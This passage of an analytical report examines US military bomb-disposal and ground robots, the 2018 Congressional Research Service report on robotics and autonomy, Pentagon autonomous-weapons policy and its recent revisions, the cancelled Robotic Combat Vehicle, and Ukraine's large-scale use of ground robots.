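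SWORDS would not have needed senior review under either reading of the directive, but the broad reading would at least have required realistic testing. The same ambiguity would apply to the improvised MARCbots. The directive would not cover the Dallas robot because, as the Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic notes, it binds only the Department of Defense, and the United States has no government-wide policy that covers the police.

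The rules may change. On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed a memorandum ordering the Pentagon to rewrite the directive. The law firm Crowell & Moring reports that the memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days, until early September, and required annual reviews afterwards. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) reports that, also in June, the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft law that would spell out what human judgment requires, including human supervision and a way to stop an attack. The draft would also create a central record of failures and near misses. A similar record for SWORDS might have settled what moved and when.

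Countries have not agreed on binding international rules for autonomous weapons. In November 2026, the 128 parties to the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons ended talks in Geneva without a mandate to negotiate a treaty, after Russia blocked formal negotiations. Talks will continue until 2028, according to Stanciuc's *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (2026). CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that the United States also opposed stronger terms and that the agreement leaves open whether future measures will be legally binding.

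## The 2018 congressional report and the step from remote control to autonomy

The Congressional Research Service report *U.S. Ground Forces Robotics and Autonomous Systems (RAS) and Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (R45392, 20 November 2018) set out the choices that military robots would bring, eight years before the Geneva talks ended without a mandate for a treaty. It covers the Army and Marine Corps. Andrew Feickert, a specialist in ground forces, coordinated the report and wrote it with a manpower specialist, a lawyer and a technology analyst. It lists questions for legislators rather than recommendations. The most pointed question is whether the United States should develop fully autonomous weapons for its ground forces. The others concern foreign military robots and how to counter them, relations with private companies, personnel, Congress's part in the legal and ethical debate, and America's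 part in any international regulation.

R45392 never names PackBot or TALON or describes their use in Iraq and Afghanistan, so it can't serve as a study of what the Army learned from them. It treats the two wars mainly as a period the military was leaving behind. The 2018 National Defense Strategy had shifted attention from insurgents to China and Russia, and the Army wanted its new robots for a war against opponents like these, which may explain the omission. Several passages are still relevant to the wartime experience.

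### Bomb disposal in the Army's plans

R45392 lists bomb disposal and route clearance among the very dangerous jobs in which robots could greatly reduce soldiers' exposure. Both also appear in the Army's robotics strategy of March 2017, which R45392 summarises. For 2017–2020, the Army wanted better EOD robots and attachments, improved route clearance and automated ground resupply. It planned fully automated convoys and unmanned combat vehicles for 2021–2030, and swarms of scouting robots and self-flying cargo aircraft for 2031–2040. The Army had partly funded the first stage, which built on work that robots already did, but had set aside only limited research money for the last, which required the most autonomy.

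Soldiers controlled ground robots in 2018 much as they had when the first PackBots went to war, with one soldier directing each robot's every movement. R45392 quotes the Pentagon's acknowledgment that it had no weapon that could search for, select and attack targets without an operator's input, and that these tasks relied heavily on teleoperation.

The main technical obstacle was driving off-road. An aircraft can follow a map of routes, heights and no-fly zones and has little to bump into, but a ground vehicle has to recognise barbed wire, minefields and antitank ditches, and use the terrain to hide from enemy fire. The Department of Defense had described a simpler version of the problem in 2009, when sensors and software could not reliably tell a shadow or a puddle from a ditch. People can do this easily, so a PackBot's operator could make the distinction by looking at the screen.

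### A disputed reading of Directive 3000.09

R45392 also misstates Pentagon policy. It says Directive 3000.09 rules out fully autonomous weapons by requiring "appropriate levels of human judgment." According to the Congressional Research Service's 2026 primer, that requirement allows them as long as a person decides to deploy the weapon.

The 2023 revision doesn't explain the difference, because the phrase was already in the earlier text. R45392 contains evidence against its own reading. It lists the tests that autonomous weapons must pass under the directive, which would be pointless if the directive ruled such weapons out. It later concludes that the Pentagon might develop them if the technology improved and no treaty prevented it. The mistake is understandable, since General Paul Selva, then vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, had told senators in 2017 that he favoured "keeping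 the restriction". But it matters in a briefing for Congress, because a member who believed that the Pentagon had already ruled out these weapons would see less need to legislate.

### One step or a leap

The Department of Defense argued for continuity in its 2009 roadmap. It said that six years of war had proved the value of unmanned systems and that their successes were probably only a fraction of what was possible. It expected that over the next 25 years operators would replace joysticks with hand signals and eventually speech, missions would last months instead of hours, and one person would supervise several machines. It also expected autonomy to increase until people mostly oversaw the machines.

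Footnote 107 of R45392 presents the opposing view, quoting a report from a 2014 expert meeting held by the International Committee of the Red Cross. According to the report, letting a remote-controlled vehicle fire without human intervention is "only one step further" in theory, but in practice it would take "a technological leap in capability" and raise serious legal and ethical questions.

The same footnote quotes the 2009 roadmap's prediction of growing autonomy but presents it as a prediction about aircraft. The roadmap applies it to unmanned systems on land, at sea and in the air, including the bomb robots.

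The roadmap's own inventory shows how far the fielded ground robots were from autonomy.

| Robot | Work | Number in April 2009 | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| PackBot and TALON, four-service program | Bomb disposal | 1,439 fielded | Remote, by radio or fibre-optic cable |
| MK 4, known as BomBot | Dropping an explosive charge beside a bomb | 1,842 fielded | Remote, by radio |
| RONS, a 700 lb (320 kg) robot | Bomb disposal | 324 fielded | Remote, by radio or fibre-optic cable |
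| MARCbot | Looking at suspicious objects | 670 fielded | Remote |
| MDARS | Patrolling military stores | 30 fielded | Semi-autonomous |
| MULE | Carrying equipment, clearing mines, armed support | 16 prototypes | Remote or semi-autonomous |
| Crusher | Research | 2 prototypes | Any mode from remote to fully autonomous |

The first four rows total 4,275 robots, all driven by people, or about 140 for every MDARS. MDARS also checked barriers and stock on its patrols. Its use shows that the Army would field a robot with some autonomy when the task was predictable enough. Crusher shows what engineers could build, but no soldier depended on it in combat.

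The two views mostly concern different functions, so they conflict less than they first appear to. The roadmap called for machines that move and sense for themselves, but projected that the decision to fire would stay with a person "for a significant period into the future". The Red Cross passage is about that decision. Hardware can also develop gradually while software changes abruptly. R45392 describes a planned robot that would carry 1,000 lb (450 kg) of an infantry squad's supplies. In theory, the Army could arm the same vehicle and make it a fully autonomous weapon.

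The wartime success of PackBot and TALON is weak support for the continuity argument. The robots worked because a trained person could apply judgement from a safer place. That was a good reason to buy more of them, but very little evidence of how well a machine would judge.

### Testing the inference item by item

The bomb robots are most useful as a precedent for procurement. The Army bought thousands of them before arranging long-term support, and it could easily do the same with autonomous machines. In 2009, the Department of Defense acknowledged that it had sometimes fielded unmanned systems without full testing and then paid to fix weaknesses that appeared in use. Such fixes would probably cost more with autonomous machines, because a software update can change how a machine behaves everywhere it operates. Remote-controlled robots offer little guide to how much retesting such an update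 requires.

The repair record is also useful, but only for short missions. PackBots and TALONs worked for a few hours with their crews nearby, and a workshop could replace a broken one. No wartime bomb robot diagnosed and repaired itself. According to the roadmap, a vehicle travelling alone has nobody aboard to change a flat tyre, and machines on missions lasting months would have to do their own diagnosis and repairs.

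The experience with counter-IED robots shows that training can lag far behind deployment, since home-base courses were still taking shape ten years after the robots arrived. But it is a poor guide to what the courses should teach. A convoy soldier could learn to drive a PackBot in a week, while supervising several self-driving vehicles is a different skill that mainly requires knowing when to step in. R45392 adds that some personnel would need a sophisticated understanding of how such systems work in order to help buy, program and test them.

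The wartime evidence most favours autonomy on the problem of radio dependence. A robot that could drive itself back after losing its signal would have spared someone a dangerous walk to retrieve it. The same evidence is less reassuring for weapons, because a jammer that cuts off the driver also cuts off the supervisor who is supposed to be able to call off an attack.

Operators trusted a TALON to follow their commands, which is different from trusting a robot to make decisions. The Pentagon called soldiers' and the public's lack of trust "a major roadblock" to autonomous systems, and the Army's reaction to SWORDS fits that description. But R45392 also describes the opposite danger, automation bias, in which people believe a computer over their own senses. In 1988 the crew of the American cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian passenger jet. There were signs that the aircraft was civilian,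 and the crew had the final say, but according to an analyst whom R45392 cites, nobody was willing to challenge the computer. Bomb robots made no judgments that their operators could defer to, so experience with them can't show how common automation bias would be with autonomous systems.

The robots provide little evidence about autonomous navigation. They showed which kerbs, stairs and rubble a small tracked vehicle could cross, but the operator chose the path. They provide no evidence about autonomous target selection, because people decided which object was suspicious before the robot set off, and SWORDS never fired in combat. A weapon that chose its own targets would have to spare civilians as well as fighters who had surrendered or been wounded. It would also have to weigh the expected military gain against harm to civilians, and R45392 notes that no clear formula exists for doing this.

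Responsibility for errors was fairly simple to assign under remote control. When Airman Churchill drove a TALON over a pressure plate near Balad, everyone knew who had been steering. With an autonomous weapon, blame might fall on the commander, the programmer, the tester or nobody, and critics cited in R45392 object that a robot can't be deterred or punished. It may also be hard to establish what an autonomous weapon did. The people closest to SWORDS disagreed about which part of it had moved and when, even though it was a far simpler machine than an autonomous weapon would be.

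### How many operators would autonomy save?

One of the main attractions of autonomy was that it would require fewer operators. R45392 describes the Army's plan for Robotic Combat Vehicles, which would scout for and escort crewed armoured vehicles. Soldiers would control the robots from inside the crewed vehicles. The Army hoped that a single soldier could eventually control "a squadron of robots", and planned to test a company-sized group of 14 in the 2023 and 2024 fiscal years.

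Fourteen vehicles need 14 drivers if each has its own, but only four if one person can handle four vehicles. Whether one person can do that depends on how often the vehicles need help. If each needs help 10 per cent of the time, independently of the others, at least two of the four will need it at the same moment about 5 per cent of the time. If each needs help 30 per cent of the time, that figure rises to 35 per cent, and a vehicle that has to wait in a battle may be destroyed. In real combat, vehicles would probably need help simultaneously more often than in this simple model, because a jammer or an ambush can stop all four at once.

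The saving of ten also leaves out repair and supervision. R45392 quotes a 2011 *Armed Forces Journal* article on the "autonomy paradox", the finding that systems designed to need fewer operators can need more people to support them. The article's example is the drone, which has no crew aboard but needs shifts of operators, mechanics and intelligence analysts on the ground. In 2009 the Department of Defense had similarly warned that automation would reduce the number of fighters but probably increase the number of maintainers. Bomb-disposal teams don't show whether robots reduce staffing, because nobody bought PackBots to shrink the teams. The robots let the same number of technicians work farther from the bomb.

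### The Robotic Combat Vehicle after 2018

The Army never fielded the Robotic Combat Vehicle. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Army's Robotic Combat Vehicle (RCV) Program* (2025), the Army originally wanted light, medium and heavy versions. In 2020 it chose QinetiQ North America, the parent company of TALON's manufacturer, to build four light prototypes. It put off the medium version in 2023 and settled on a single chassis in 2024. After the Army assessed off-road driving software in June 2024, an official said that industry was "nowhere near where people think". The first unit was due to receive vehicles in 2028, but the Army reportedly stopped development in May 2025.

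The Army also objected to choosing a single supplier and paying almost $3 million per vehicle. Companies had complained that it was assembling the robot piece by piece without a clear plan for competition. By August 2025 the Army had turned to commercial vehicles costing at most $650,000 each, as the conference organiser IDGA reports in *From RCV to UGCRV the Army Resets Its Unmanned Ground Strategy*.

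Congress had set a goal, in legislation for the 2001 fiscal year, that a third of the Army's operational ground combat vehicles be unmanned by 2015, but the goal was missed. The 2018 caution about cross-country driving proved sounder than the timetables, though the technology has since advanced. In the U.S. Army's *Army advances research in robotics, AI and autonomy*, Udam Silva, who managed a research program on the problem, said that its vehicles could drive themselves through dense vegetation "at operational speeds". Silva also said that Army vehicles must account for cover, concealment and formations, and these are harder problems than avoiding trees.

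Remote control is still in use. In April 2026, soldiers of the 101st Airborne Division carried cargo on a six-wheeled robot called Hunter Wolf during an exercise in Louisiana. DefenseScoop (2026) reports that troops used another version armed with a remotely operated .50-calibre machine gun, much like SWORDS nearly two decades earlier.

### Ground robots in Ukraine

Ukraine has used ground robots on a far larger scale than the United States did in Iraq or Afghanistan. The Ukrainian Defence Ministry counted 31,398 missions in October 2026, up from 7,511 in January (Farrell, 2026, *Ukraine's ground drones complete over 30,000 missions in record month*). The Pentagon counted just over 30,000 missions for all its ground robots from the start of the wars to October 2008. The military news outlet SOFX reports that Ukraine ordered 25,000 ground robots for the first half of 2026, more than twice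 its total for 2025.

The two mission counts cover different work. Most Ukrainian missions are supply runs, because small Russian attack drones have made the roads near the front too dangerous for ordinary vehicles. The robots also evacuate the wounded, scout, lay and clear mines, launch drones and attack. Units earn points for each successful mission and can spend them on equipment, which gives them a reason to report as many as possible. Even so, over-reporting alone is unlikely to explain a fourfold rise in nine months. A lieutenant told The Guardian that robots handled about 90 per cent of the army's front-line logistics.

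Armed robots have had mixed results. In November 2026, Defense Express' *Russian Sources Report Large-Scale Ukrainian Ground Robotic Assault Near Lyman* described an attack by 28 of them, some carrying grenade launchers or anti-tank weapons and others built to blow themselves up. Axe's *Ukraine just sent 28 armed robots at Russian lines with zero soldiers* (2026) reports that Russian drones defeated the robots. The account comes from the Russian side, which had an interest in the result. The attack is not in itself evidence of autonomy, because an operator could have controlled each robot remotely even with no soldiers on the ground.

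Better evidence came later that month, when a Ukrainian National Guard regiment reported that a robot had driven itself nearly 20 km on a combat mission. UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine Sends AI-Powered Ground Robot on Autonomous Battlefield Mission in World First* calls it the first reported mission of its kind. If so, people presumably steered nearly all of October's 31,398 missions. The regiment said self-driving could keep robots moving when the Starlink satellite link or other communications fail, and would free operators to watch for mines and drones.

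The robot used cameras and other sensors to recognise terrain and avoid obstacles, but it followed a route that people had chosen. Soldiers had already scanned the route with a laser to build a three-dimensional model. That preparation makes sense for a supply track that robots use every day, but it would help a bomb-disposal team much less, because the team usually arrives at a place it has never scanned to look at an object it can't yet identify.
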